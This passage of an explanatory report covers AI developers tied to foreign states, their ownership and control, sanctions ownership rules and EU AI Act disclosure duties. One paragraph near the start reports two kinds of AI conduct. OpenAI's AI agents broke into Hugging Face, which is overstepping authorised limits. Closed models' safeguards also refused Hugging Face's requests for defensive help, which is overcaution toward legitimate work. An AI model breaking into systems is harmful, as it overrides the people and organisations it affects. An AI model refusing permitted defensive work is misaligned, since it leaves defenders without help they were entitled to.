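# Disclosure, audit and sanctions for AI developers tied to foreign states

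## State-tied AI developers and where legal reach ends

A state-tied AI developer is a company or institute that builds AI models and in which state bodies hold shares, board seats, special voting rights or other means of influence. China, the Gulf states and Russia all have such developers. People in Europe and America can use their models through the developers' online services or by downloading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run on their own machines. In both cases, most or all of the developer's records, staff and assets remain in its home country. Officials in Brussels or Washington may want to know what data went into a model, who can read users' queries, or whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. They can ask Beijing or Riyadh, but no Western authority can compel an answer there.

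Western companies sometimes depend on these models, even during a security breach. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the American platform where many developers publish open models. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their built-in safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese trade-press article. Hugging Face then turned to GLM, the model family of the Beijing company Zhipu; The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the version as GLM-5.2. Ordinary commercial use has grown too. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models handled 63 percent of business traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in the first week of July 2026, up from 4.5 percent at the start of 2025. OpenRouter is designed for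 customers who want to choose among models, so the share across all businesses is probably a good deal lower.

These models are also close to the best available. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind publicly available closed models, close to the four-month average that the research institute Epoch AI measured earlier in the year. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, found a longer lag on cyber tasks, six to seven months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. In October Inc. Russia (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of only 3 percent on benchmark scores, but in late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*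 gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, on a recently revised index. If lags of three to seven months persist, an ability that worries regulators in a closed model in spring could be available in a downloadable model by winter, from a developer they may be unable to question.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three parts, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains. Authority to prescribe is the power to make law for people, property or conduct. Authority to adjudicate is the power to apply that law, generally in a court. Authority to enforce is the power to compel people to obey it. International law lets a state prescribe law beyond its borders within limits. For example, it may make rules for its own nationals in other countries or for foreign conduct that threatens its security.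 Authority to enforce hardly extends abroad at all. A state's officers may not search, seize or arrest on another state's territory without that state's consent, and even delivering a summons there can bring a diplomatic protest.

The United States, for example, taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American teacher in Lyon who earns enough must file a return with the Internal Revenue Service. If she ignores a tax bill, the agency can add penalties and take the money from her savings account in Ohio. But it cannot send an agent to search her desk in Lyon without the French authorities, who may or may not help. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that criminal investigations inside another country likewise depend on that country's consent or acquiescence.

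The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, so a Beijing developer can have duties under it. But the European Commission cannot enter the developer's offices in Beijing. "Legal reach" here means the area within which an authority can enforce its rules, which is usually smaller than the area the rules are meant to cover.

In practice, an authority's reach depends on what the developer keeps inside the territory. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) defines enforcement as the ability to "induce or compel compliance or to punish noncompliance". A state can do a fair amount of this punishing at home, by fining a local subsidiary or ordering local app stores and cloud companies to stop carrying a product. Alibaba has a lot within reach of US and German authorities, because its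 shares trade in New York and its cloud business runs data centres in Germany. A research institute that posts a file online and takes no money from Europe has almost nothing there to lose, and the file will keep circulating among people who have already copied it.

These limits apply whether or not a state owns the developer. A Western inspector has no more power over a private company in Hangzhou than over a state laboratory there, and a Chinese inspector is equally limited in San Francisco. State ties matter because inspectors usually have to ask the local authorities for evidence, and a government that has invested in the developer must decide whether to help a foreigner examine its own investment. It may refuse in order to protect that investment, or agree because it wants foreign buyers to trust the developer's products. A state shareholding is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing;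 the US government, for example, took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

### Five instruments and the questions they answer

Governments and customers have five main instruments for learning about or restricting an AI developer tied to a foreign state. People often confuse what one instrument shows with what another does, for example by reading a trade restriction as a finding that a model is unsafe.

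| Instrument | What it is | Question it can answer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | A legal obligation to publish information or give it to an authority | What has the developer declared, and who is liable if the declaration is false? | An authority that can penalise silence |
| Audit | An examination by someone independent of the developer, with access to its records, systems or staff | Do the declarations match what happened inside? | The developer's cooperation, and often its government's |
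| Outside testing | Evaluation of a model through its published weights or public service, without access to the developer's records | What can the model do, and what does it refuse to do? | The weights, or an account with the service |
| Safety commitment | A public promise by a developer about how it will assess and limit the risks of its models, usually not legally binding | What standard has the developer accepted for itself? | The developer's willingness to promise |
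| Sanctions listing | An official naming of a company that restricts dealings with it, including export-control lists, which lawyers distinguish from sanctions proper | Which dealings does a government restrict, and on what stated ground? | A decision by the listing government alone |

Zhipu is a useful case because several of these already apply to it. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments along with 15 other companies. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter article, describes it as the first Chinese company to do so publicly. Outsiders can hold Zhipu to the text it signed, though no court will enforce it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. It found that most risk management in the industry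 was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law.

Outside testing has gone furthest. Two government bodies, AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) and CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation), have each evaluated GLM-5.2 and compared its hacking ability with that of closed models. Open weights allow such testing without permission from the developer, Zhipu. But they do not reveal where Zhipu got its training data, what its own safety tests found before release, or whether an official ever asked it to change something. An audit could examine all three, but only if Zhipu opened its files.

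In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company. It said Zhipu's research helped to modernise China's military, and Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis. Neither statement describes how Zhipu's GLM models behave. Zhipu does have binding disclosure duties in Hong Kong, where its shares have traded since January 2026. It must give investors there regular accounts and the names of its large shareholders.

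Closed models give outside testers fewer options. A tester who can reach a model only through the developer's service sends every question to the developer's servers, and the developer can change the model between tests. This matters more as Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's Qwen 4 is one example.

### The main developers and their ties to the state

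The label "state-tied" covers government laboratories and stock-market companies alike.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is a government research centre, part of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council. It makes the Falcon models and publishes their weights. Its tie to the government is clear without tracing shareholders, but that tie alone does not show how much day-to-day say officials have over a given model.

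The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit institute founded in 2018 with backing from China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. Western programmers are more likely to know it as a supplier of components than as a chatbot maker. Its BGE models turn text into numbers so that software can search it, and its Emu models handle text, images and video. It releases much of this openly, and @IT lists it with IBM and Nvidia as a developer whose models carry OpenMDW, a licence written for AI models.

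Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025 and owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its board. Its language model, ALLaM, specialises in Arabic and originated in the government's data and AI authority. Humain also builds data centres and needs American chips for them, which gives the US government leverage over it that has little to do with AI law.

Sber, Russia's largest bank, develops the GigaChat models and published the weights of several of them in late 2025. The Russian state holds a controlling stake of half the bank's shares plus one. Unlike a government institute, however, Sber also has many private shareholders and the reporting practices of a large listed bank.

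G42, in Abu Dhabi, is harder to classify. It is formally a private technology group, with Microsoft among its investors, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and the state fund Mubadala holds a stake. G42's best-known models are the Jais family, which work in Arabic and English. The group has more contact with Western safety work than most developers on this list. It signed the Seoul commitments, as did the Technology Innovation Institute, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the industry reviewers of their report.

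Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, grew out of research at Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, and later took money from the investment funds of several Chinese cities. Its newest model, GLM-5.4, came out on 23 November 2026. A larger one, GLM-5.5, is late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It also warns that new US limits on renting chips overseas could push the release into 2027.

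Liang Wenfeng, the founder of Hangzhou-based DeepSeek, owned almost all of the company until the middle of 2026. In its first outside funding round, a government-backed AI fund contributed about $150 million, or roughly 2%, of the more than $7.4 billion raised, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Yet The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that the fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights. More state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek's current open-weight models include V4, released in April 2026, and V4.1 Flash, released in September.

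Alibaba, the online retail and cloud company, has the loosest formal tie of the eight. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong and no state body holds a controlling stake, though @IT, summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, lists it among the companies that China supports through an $8 billion national fund and other means. Alibaba offers its AI model Qwen 4 only as a paid service. For the previous generation, Qwen 3.8, it released a small version under a permissive licence and restricted commercial use of the largest. Shareholdings may be a poor guide to state influence over such a company, because a government that licenses its products and buys its cloud services can put pressure on it without owning any shares.

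## Finding out who owns and controls the developer

Anyone applying a disclosure duty or planning an audit must first work out which legal entity has to answer and who can give it orders. Its owners may not control it. A founder can own a small fraction of the shares but control a large fraction of the votes, and a city government can supply most of a fund's money while a private manager decides how the fund votes. An investigator therefore needs one list of who owns the shares and another of who can appoint directors, block decisions or cut off funding.

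The search begins with the exact legal name, because "Zhipu" and "DeepSeek" are brands. The Zhipu company listed in Hong Kong is Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited. It has subsidiaries in Beijing and Tianjin that also provide model services, so a customer's contract may be with one of them.

### Where to look

Company registers, listing documents and funding announcements are mostly useful for finding out who owns the developer. The other sources below help establish who controls it, and an investigator can usually leave them until the main shareholders are clear.

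| Source | What an investigator can establish | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | Legal name, direct shareholders, legal representative | Owners further up the chain; private voting agreements |
| Listing documents | Large shareholders, voting agreements, past funding rounds | Small investors inside each fund; changes since the filing date |
| Funding announcements and press reports | Who claims to have invested, and roughly how much | Voting rights; whether the deal closed |
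| Board biographies | Directors' past and present government posts | Who nominated them; officials with influence but no seat |
| Articles of association and shareholder agreements | Special voting rights, vetoes, rights to appoint directors | Special rights in a subsidiary; unpublished side agreements |
| Party committee notices | That a committee exists, and who leads it | Whether it has ever changed a business decision |
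| Procurement notices and customer lists | Sales to ministries, police or armed forces | Sales through resellers; secret contracts |
| Loan notes in the accounts | Which banks lend, and against what security | Official pressure on a bank to lend or to stop lending |

A register usually shows only one layer of ownership. If a fund holds 4 percent of a developer, the investigator has to look up the fund, then the fund's owners, and so on until the chain ends in a person, a widely held company or a government body. Most Chinese investment funds are limited partnerships, in which a general partner runs the fund and votes its shares, while limited partners put in nearly all the money and normally have no say in the voting. The investigator should record both kinds of partner. In China the chain often ends at a State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, or SASAC, the office that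 holds a government's shares in companies. The national government has a SASAC, and so do cities and even city districts.

### Zhipu's shareholders

Zhipu published a prospectus on 30 December 2025, before its shares began trading in Hong Kong. By then it had raised over RMB8.36 billion in eight funding rounds. Its founders and their associates held about 33.03 percent of the shares and had signed a concert party agreement, a contract to vote the same way. Two partnerships that hold shares for staff own half of that stake. One of them has 426 current and former employees as limited partners, who are entitled to the profits but cannot vote. Liu Debing, the chairman, is the sole general partner of both partnerships and also controls a third holding company. He directly owns 0.23 percent of Zhipu but controls about 25 percent of the votes.

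The sale of new shares cut the stake of the founders' group to 30.2 percent, just above the 30 percent at which Hong Kong's rules treat someone as a controlling shareholder. No state body comes close to that alone. The largest holding backed mostly by state money, that of a Tianjin fund called Haihe Fuxin Youda, was 3.90 percent before the sale. But there are many such funds, and the table adds up the holdings of those that can be traced to Chinese state bodies through Zhipu's own descriptions of its investors.

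| Who runs the fund, and whose money it is | Funds | Before the share sale | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State manager, nearly all state money | Zhongguancun Science City, Zhuhai Huafa, Beijing's AI Fund, Hangzhou Chengtou, Daxing Industrial Fund, High-tech Orinno | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Private manager, mostly state money | Haihe Fuxin Youda, Zhihui Linghang, Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund, Junlian Jinfan | 8.0% | 7.4% |
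| State manager, mostly other investors' money | Dachen Chuanghong | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| All eleven | | about 20% | about 18% |

For votes, the relevant figure is the share held by state-controlled fund managers, which was about 11 percent after the sale (a private firm, Qiming, helps to run one of those funds). For money at stake, it is the share held by funds with mostly state money, about 16.5 percent. An official who wrote "the state owns 18 percent of Zhipu" would be mixing the two measures. A foreign state also had a stake before the sale, through the 1.23 percent held by Prosperity7, an investment arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco.

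These totals could be too low. Zhipu generally named a fund's limited partners only if they held 30 percent or more of it, so a city government with 29 percent of a fund would not appear. Dachen Chuanghong has 49 limited partners that Zhipu did not name. Zhipu also gave few details about investors holding less than 1 percent of its shares.

Most of the state money in Zhipu came in its last round before the listing, which was completed in stages between December 2024 and May 2025. That round raised RMB4,377 million, more than half of everything the company had ever raised, and about RMB3.65 billion of it came from funds with a state manager or mostly state money. An investigator in the summer of 2024 would have found a company financed largely by venture capital firms and by internet groups such as Meituan, Ant and Tencent. The investigator could reasonably have described its state ties as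 slight, although that description was wrong a year later.

Before the listing, Zhipu's investors had the usual venture investor rights, including rights to information and to nominate directors. Legend Capital, a Chinese venture firm, had used its right to put Li Jiaqing on the board. A June 2025 agreement ended all these special rights by the time of the listing. The state funds' investments therefore no longer give them a contractual claim to a board seat, and they vote as ordinary shareholders. They may still matter to Zhipu in other ways, for example if the same city governments buy its products.

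Chinese law bars the existing shareholders from selling for twelve months after the listing. The state funds should therefore still have at least the same number of shares until January 2027, although their percentages will have fallen if Zhipu has issued more. After that, each fund could sell its whole stake without filing a public notice, because none of them holds the 5 percent at which Hong Kong requires one.

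The prospectus is less helpful about customers and lenders. Zhipu's five largest customers brought in 40 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025, and the largest brought in 11 percent. The company sells to public bodies as well as businesses, but Hong Kong issuers commonly refer to big customers as "Customer A" and so on, so an investigator has to match them with Chinese procurement notices. This is worth doing because a ministry that accounts for a tenth of sales could have more influence than a district fund with 1 percent of the shares. Zhipu's finance costs rose from RMB12 million in the first half of 2024 to RMB53 million a year later, which suggests more borrowing. China's largest banks are state-owned, so a loan from one of them is ordinary, but unusually easy terms would be stronger evidence of state support.

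### Golden shares and Party committees

A small stake can give a government large rights over a company. In May 2025 the chairmen of the House Select Committee on the CCP and Senate Aging Committee (2025) wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), urging it to use its powers to suspend or delist Chinese companies. Their letter described "golden shares", which are stakes, typically under 1 percent, that give a Chinese government agency a board seat and a veto over certain decisions. They marked six of the 20 companies in their table as having such shares, including Alibaba and Baidu.

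According to the chairmen, the golden shares at Alibaba are in its subsidiaries, so the parent company's list of shareholders would not show them. An investigator can find them by checking the register entry for every subsidiary that runs an app, holds a licence or stores user data, and looking for a new shareholder with about 1 percent. The articles of association may then show what that shareholder can veto. Zhipu's subsidiaries still need this check, because the agreement of June 2025 dealt with investors' special rights in the listed company.

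Party committees are easier to find but harder to interpret, because an outsider cannot tell from a committee's existence alone what it does. Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate, and the Party's own rules call for a branch wherever three or more members work. The American chairmen found a branch at 17 of their 20 companies and were unsure about the other three; they noted that hosting one "is typical in the PRC". Alibaba's committee dates from 2008 and has over 2,000 members. A committee might spend its time on study sessions and volunteer days, or it might review appointments and content decisions.

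Knowing that a company has a Party branch is less useful than knowing whether the committee's secretary also sits on the board or runs a department such as content review, and whether the articles of association require the board to consult the committee before major decisions. The law gives Party organisations a leading role in state-funded companies, including discussion of major business matters, so a committee in such a company deserves closer scrutiny than one in a private start-up.

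### DeepSeek, G42 and Sber

Ownership is harder to trace when a developer has no prospectus, as with DeepSeek. Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026) notes that DeepSeek, as a private company, has no routine disclosure obligations and never announced its first outside funding round. Some of the best public evidence came from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker listed on a Chinese stock exchange. Korrun told its investors in July 2026 that it had put 40 million yuan into a 2.9 billion yuan fund, which had bought an indirect 0.8265 percent stake in DeepSeek. Korrun's share of that stake amounts to 0.0114 percent of DeepSeek. Jiuan Medical, another listed company, disclosed a stake of about 0.21 percent. Neither company specified in its filing what rights came with the investment or whether the shares were new.

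Press reports conflict on which state funds have invested in DeepSeek. On 6 May 2026, Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026) described talks in which China's state semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, would lead a funding round. About two weeks later, *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), published by the Indonesian news site JawaPos and drawing on Fortune, treated the Big Fund's investment as complete. But in June, The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) reported that a different fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, was finalising talks with DeepSeek. Mint later put a government-backed AI fund's contribution at about $150 million. An investigator should record the AI fund as a reported investor and the Big Fund as unconfirmed until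 a filing or register entry settles the question.

At the valuation of about $51.8 billion implied by Korrun's filing, $150 million buys roughly 0.3 percent of the company. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled 89.5 percent before the round, according to Exame, and he kept control afterwards. The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reports that investors had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages, and Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, describes him leading the round himself. The manager of such a partnership normally votes on behalf of all its investors, but The Decoder reports that the state fund, alone among outside investors, kept its votes. This is more interesting than the size of the stake because it suggests that the fund wanted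 something besides a financial return, or at least that it could get terms that Tencent could not.

This account is already becoming outdated. The Information reported that state-backed institutions joined a later and much larger funding round, which raises the same questions about the size of their stakes and their voting rights. Reuters reported in July that DeepSeek was preparing to list in Shanghai. A prospectus for that listing would replace most of this partial information.

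G42 in Abu Dhabi has no prospectus either, and the United Arab Emirates does not open its register of ultimate owners to the public. The most useful source is therefore the board members' biographies. The chairman is also national security adviser, which is a stronger sign of state influence than the exact size of the stake held by Mubadala, the state fund. One shareholder, Microsoft, is within American legal reach. It invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board, so a US authority could put some of its questions about G42's governance to Microsoft.

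Sber's controlling owner is easy to identify. The Russian state holds a majority stake, which is enough to elect most of the board. Other details are harder to find because, since 2022, Russian rules have let companies exposed to sanctions withhold information they once had to publish, including directors' names. An investigator may find that Sber's 2021 filings are fuller than recent ones, and will have to note the age of any facts taken from them.

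### Adding up the state's stake

Suppose a developer has the shareholders in the table below. A state holding company owns 80 percent of company B, and private investors own the rest. The United States has imposed asset-freezing sanctions on the holding company but not on any of the other shareholders.

| Shareholder | Stake in the developer | State total, counting B whole | State total, multiplying through B | Counted under the 50 percent rule |
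|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State fund A | 22% | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| Company B | 18% | 18% | 14.4% | 18% |
| A state university | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| The public | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 52% | 48.4% | 18% |

The state has a majority of the votes but not of the dividends. Multiplying 18 percent by 80 percent, which gives 14.4 percent, is right for dividends because private investors in B receive a fifth of whatever B earns. Korrun's 0.0114 percent of DeepSeek is calculated the same way. For votes, 52 percent is the better figure, since the holding company can decide how B votes all of its 18 percent.

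Even so, the founders are the largest bloc that has agreed to vote together. The state's 52 percent gives it a majority only if the fund, company B and the university also vote together, and they may answer to officials with different aims. A city fund might want jobs in its own district, while the university wants computing time for its researchers. A careful report would give the 52 percent figure and, if there is no evidence that the three coordinate, say so.

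The last column shows whether sanctions on the holding company automatically apply to the developer. Under the US Treasury's 50 percent rule, they do if sanctioned parties together own at least half of the developer, directly or indirectly. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) explained how it counts ownership in 2014 guidance and later answers to common questions. If a sanctioned party owns at least half of an intermediate company, OFAC treats that company as sanctioned too and counts its entire stake. In one OFAC example, a sanctioned person owns 50 percent of Entity A and 10 percent of Entity B, and Entity A owns 40 percent of Entity B. OFAC adds the 10 and 40 percent stakes, so Entity B is covered, whereas counting only half of Entity A's stake would have given a total of 30 percent.

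So the invented company B counts for 18 percent, not 14.4, and the developer is not covered. If Washington also sanctioned state fund A and the university, the count would be 52 percent and the developer would be covered without being named on a list. If the holding company owned only 45 percent of B, B would not count. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, which the US government has suspended, uses the same method for the Entity List.

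The rule considers only ownership. A 1 percent golden share with a veto over every model release would add only 1 percent to the total. Britain and the EU also consider whether a sanctioned party controls the company by other means, so they can reach a different conclusion from the same facts. The eleven funds in the earlier table together hold about 18 percent of Zhipu, far below half, but this total would hardly matter because the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List by name.

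### Does Chinese law keep state ties secret?

The chairmen of the House Select Committee and the Senate Aging Committee concluded in their letter that Chinese law compels companies to hide the Party's control. They wrote that China's amended Counterespionage Law makes information about military ties, state ownership and Party influence a national secret, and they pointed to a rule against disclosures that "misrepresent or disparage" national policy. They came close to claiming that Chinese companies cannot lawfully disclose their ties to the state, which would make it pointless to trace those ties through filings.

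Zhipu's public prospectus is strong evidence that Chinese companies can disclose state ownership. It named the state asset commissions (SASACs) of Beijing, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and several city districts as the ultimate controllers of its investors, and gave percentages. The listing also required a filing with China's securities regulator. Weibo, the social media company, disclosed a golden share in its reports to the SEC: a firm linked to China's internet regulator had bought 1 percent of a Weibo subsidiary in 2020 and could appoint a director there.

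The statutes are also narrower than the letter suggests, though vague. The Counterespionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers state secrets and other documents and data relating to "national security and interests", but it does not name state ownership or Party influence as protected categories. An official could still stretch that phrase to cover research into a company's military customers, so such research would be risky for a consultant in Shanghai. The rule on disparagement, Article 12 of the 2023 measures on overseas listings, concerns how securities firms and professional advisers describe Chinese laws, policies, courts and business conditions. It may well lead a lawyer to soften a warning about political risk, but it does not forbid listing a company's shareholders.

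The chairmen's argument is stronger on informal influence. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it, so a developer that received such a request could not lawfully disclose it. Outside research has also become harder. A witness told the House committee in 2023 that companies could no longer do due diligence before a deal in China, and in the same year Chinese data firms cut foreign customers off from some corporate records. Separate rules on confidentiality and archives limit what companies may provide when they list shares abroad.

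If a listed developer's prospectus shows no large state shareholder, there probably is none, because the company and its banks risk penalties in Hong Kong for leaving one out. But if the prospectus doesn't mention instructions from security agencies, that is no evidence of whether the developer received any. A 2020 American law goes a little beyond shareholdings by requiring some foreign companies to tell the SEC what share of them governments own and which Communist Party officials sit on their boards. It applies only to companies whose auditors US inspectors cannot examine, and these disclosures would not reveal a secret request.

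### Should state ties bring extra duties?

Supporters of extra duties argue first that a government has a conflict of interest when it must decide whether foreigners may inspect a developer it has invested in. The same government may also license the developer's models and regulate its data. Supporters add that these ties are spreading. The JawaPos article cites figures from PitchBook, a financial data firm, showing that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018. It also reports that since April 2026 Chinese authorities have required strategic AI companies to get approval before taking American money, which gives the state a say over who owns a company even when the state has no stake in it.

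The American chairmen went further, arguing that no company in China is truly private because every one must assist the intelligence services on request. They may be right, but their argument undermines a rule based on shareholdings. If the founder of a wholly private start-up has the same legal obligations as a state laboratory, the size of the state's stake is a poor guide to the risk. A duty triggered by state ownership would not have applied to DeepSeek, which had no outside investors in early 2025, when Italy blocked its app and Australia banned it from government devices.

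Western developers have state ties too. The US government owns part of Intel and, according to The Wire China, has discussed buying stakes in OpenAI and other large AI laboratories before they go public. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. US agencies can also serve companies with secret orders for data. If a European regulator imposed extra duties on developers that have state investors, hold defence contracts or can be served with secret orders, many of those duties would also apply to Californian companies.

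The usual reply is that American companies can fight such orders in independent courts, and some have. That matters, but it reassures Americans more than anyone else. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, one of the main US surveillance laws, targets foreigners outside the United States, and a user in Lyon has few ways to challenge it. A better reply is that the EU can fine OpenAI and Google in Europe if they refuse to answer, but has much less legal power over a developer with no presence there. This difference does not depend on either government owning shares.

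When several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, China's foreign ministry replied that the Chinese government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and it accused other countries of turning trade and technology into security issues. The denial is hard to rely on because outsiders cannot check it and Chinese law permits many requests for data. The accusation has some merit, since American officials have made claims about state ties that did not hold up when challenged. The Defense Department labelled Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, a military company, but a US court blocked the label in 2021 for lack of evidence. The chairmen's letter mentions that ruling but still lists Luokung among its high-risk companies.

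State ties seem to justify asking a developer more questions about who can give it instructions, but not presuming that its models are more dangerous. It is probably fairest to impose heavier duties when the regulator cannot verify the answers, regardless of where the developer comes from or who owns it. If a government still wants an ownership test, it should add state holdings together, count special rights separately, and give the developer a chance to contest the result. A threshold of 10 or 25 percent for any single state shareholder would miss both Zhipu, where the state's holdings are spread over many funds, and DeepSeek, where the first state investor had about 0.3 percent and a vote.

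## Working out which disclosure duties apply

Once an assessor knows which company is behind a model, they need to find out what the law requires that company to disclose. Answering four questions is usually enough. Taking them in order saves time, because a "no" to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Does anyone offer the model in the territory?
2. Which company counts as its provider or developer there?
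3. Did the model's training, or the company's revenue, pass a threshold?
4. Does an open-source exemption remove some of the duties?

The EU's AI Act and the American state laws don't base disclosure duties directly on ownership, so they treat a government laboratory much like a private start-up. A state owner can still affect which duties apply in California, where the law adds together the revenues of companies under common control.

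### Is the model on the EU market?

The AI Act applies to foreign providers under a clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets that clause. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission considers a model placed on the market when the developer first makes it available in the EU, whether as a download, through an API, on a cloud service or inside a chatbot.

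A model supplied for free can still be covered, but the supply must be part of a commercial activity. Zhipu and DeepSeek sell access to their models, so they clearly qualify. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, a government institute that gives its weights away, is a harder case. It has no exemption for being a state body, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, but it could argue that a free research release is not commercial. That argument is weaker for its Falcon models, because the institute's parent council set up a company, AI71, to build commercial products on them.

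The model must also be general-purpose. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The rules probably don't cover the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's BGE models, which generate none of these, but they could cover its Emu models.

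Developers of general-purpose models first released in the EU since 2 August 2025 must already comply with the EU AI Act's duties for such models, while developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules on high-risk systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments did not postpone these duties.

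A model's first release date can be hard to determine because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and developed R1, V3.1 and V3.2 from it, so it could argue that all four have until August 2027 to comply, even though V3.2 came out in late 2025. It could not argue this for V4, a much larger model released in April 2026.

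### What an ordinary provider must disclose

European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- **Technical documentation**, covering how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider keeps this up to date and hands it over if the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, asks for it.
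- **Information for customers** who build the model into their own products, including its capabilities and limitations.
- **A copyright policy**, which must include a way to identify and respect website owners' and publishers' refusals to let others mine their content.
- **A public summary of the training content**, on a template from the AI Office.

An outside assessor can check the last item most easily, because it should be on the developer's website. The technical documentation would be far more informative. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the model's architecture, training and testing data, the computing resources used and the energy consumed. The public has no right to see this documentation, but a national regulator can ask the AI Office to request it.

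Under Article 54 of the Act, a provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before it releases the model. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and cooperates with the authorities. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) adds that the mandate must let the AI Office deal with the representative in addition to, or instead of, the provider. EU law already uses such representatives in data protection and several other fields (Friedl, 2025).

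A representative who believes that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. For a developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi, that resignation could be the AI Office's first sign of trouble. An assessor should therefore ask for the mandate itself, its date, and confirmation that the representative holds the documentation, because these show much more than a name and postal address.

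### What the open-source exemption removes

If a developer releases a model openly and the model does not present systemic risk, the developer does not have to prepare the technical documentation, provide the information for customers or appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy, publish a training summary and cooperate with the Commission.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its architecture and usage information along with the weights. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use, require large users to buy a separate licence or charge for certain uses. It accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not discriminate.

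Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4 both carry the very permissive MIT licence, so they should meet the licence condition. Both companies also sell access through their own services, but this does not disqualify the models from the exemption, because users can download the weights and run them without paying. Alibaba's duties vary by model. The small version of Qwen 3.8 may qualify for the exemption, but the largest version does not because its licence restricts commercial use, and neither does the closed Qwen 4. If Alibaba offers the two non-exempt models in the EU, it needs full documentation and a representative for them.

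The exemption's supporters argue that published weights already make a model transparent and that open models help European research. The Commission accepts that weights may reveal little about training data or copyright compliance, so the duties on those two subjects still apply. Dropping the requirement for a European representative is harder to justify, because publishing weights does not give the AI Office a contact in Europe, and a contact would help most when a foreign developer has no office or customers there. The exemption probably makes sense for a university group with a small model, but less so for a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

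The developer of a systemic-risk model loses the exemption, however open the licence. It must evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model is a systemic-risk model if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

### Estimating the training compute

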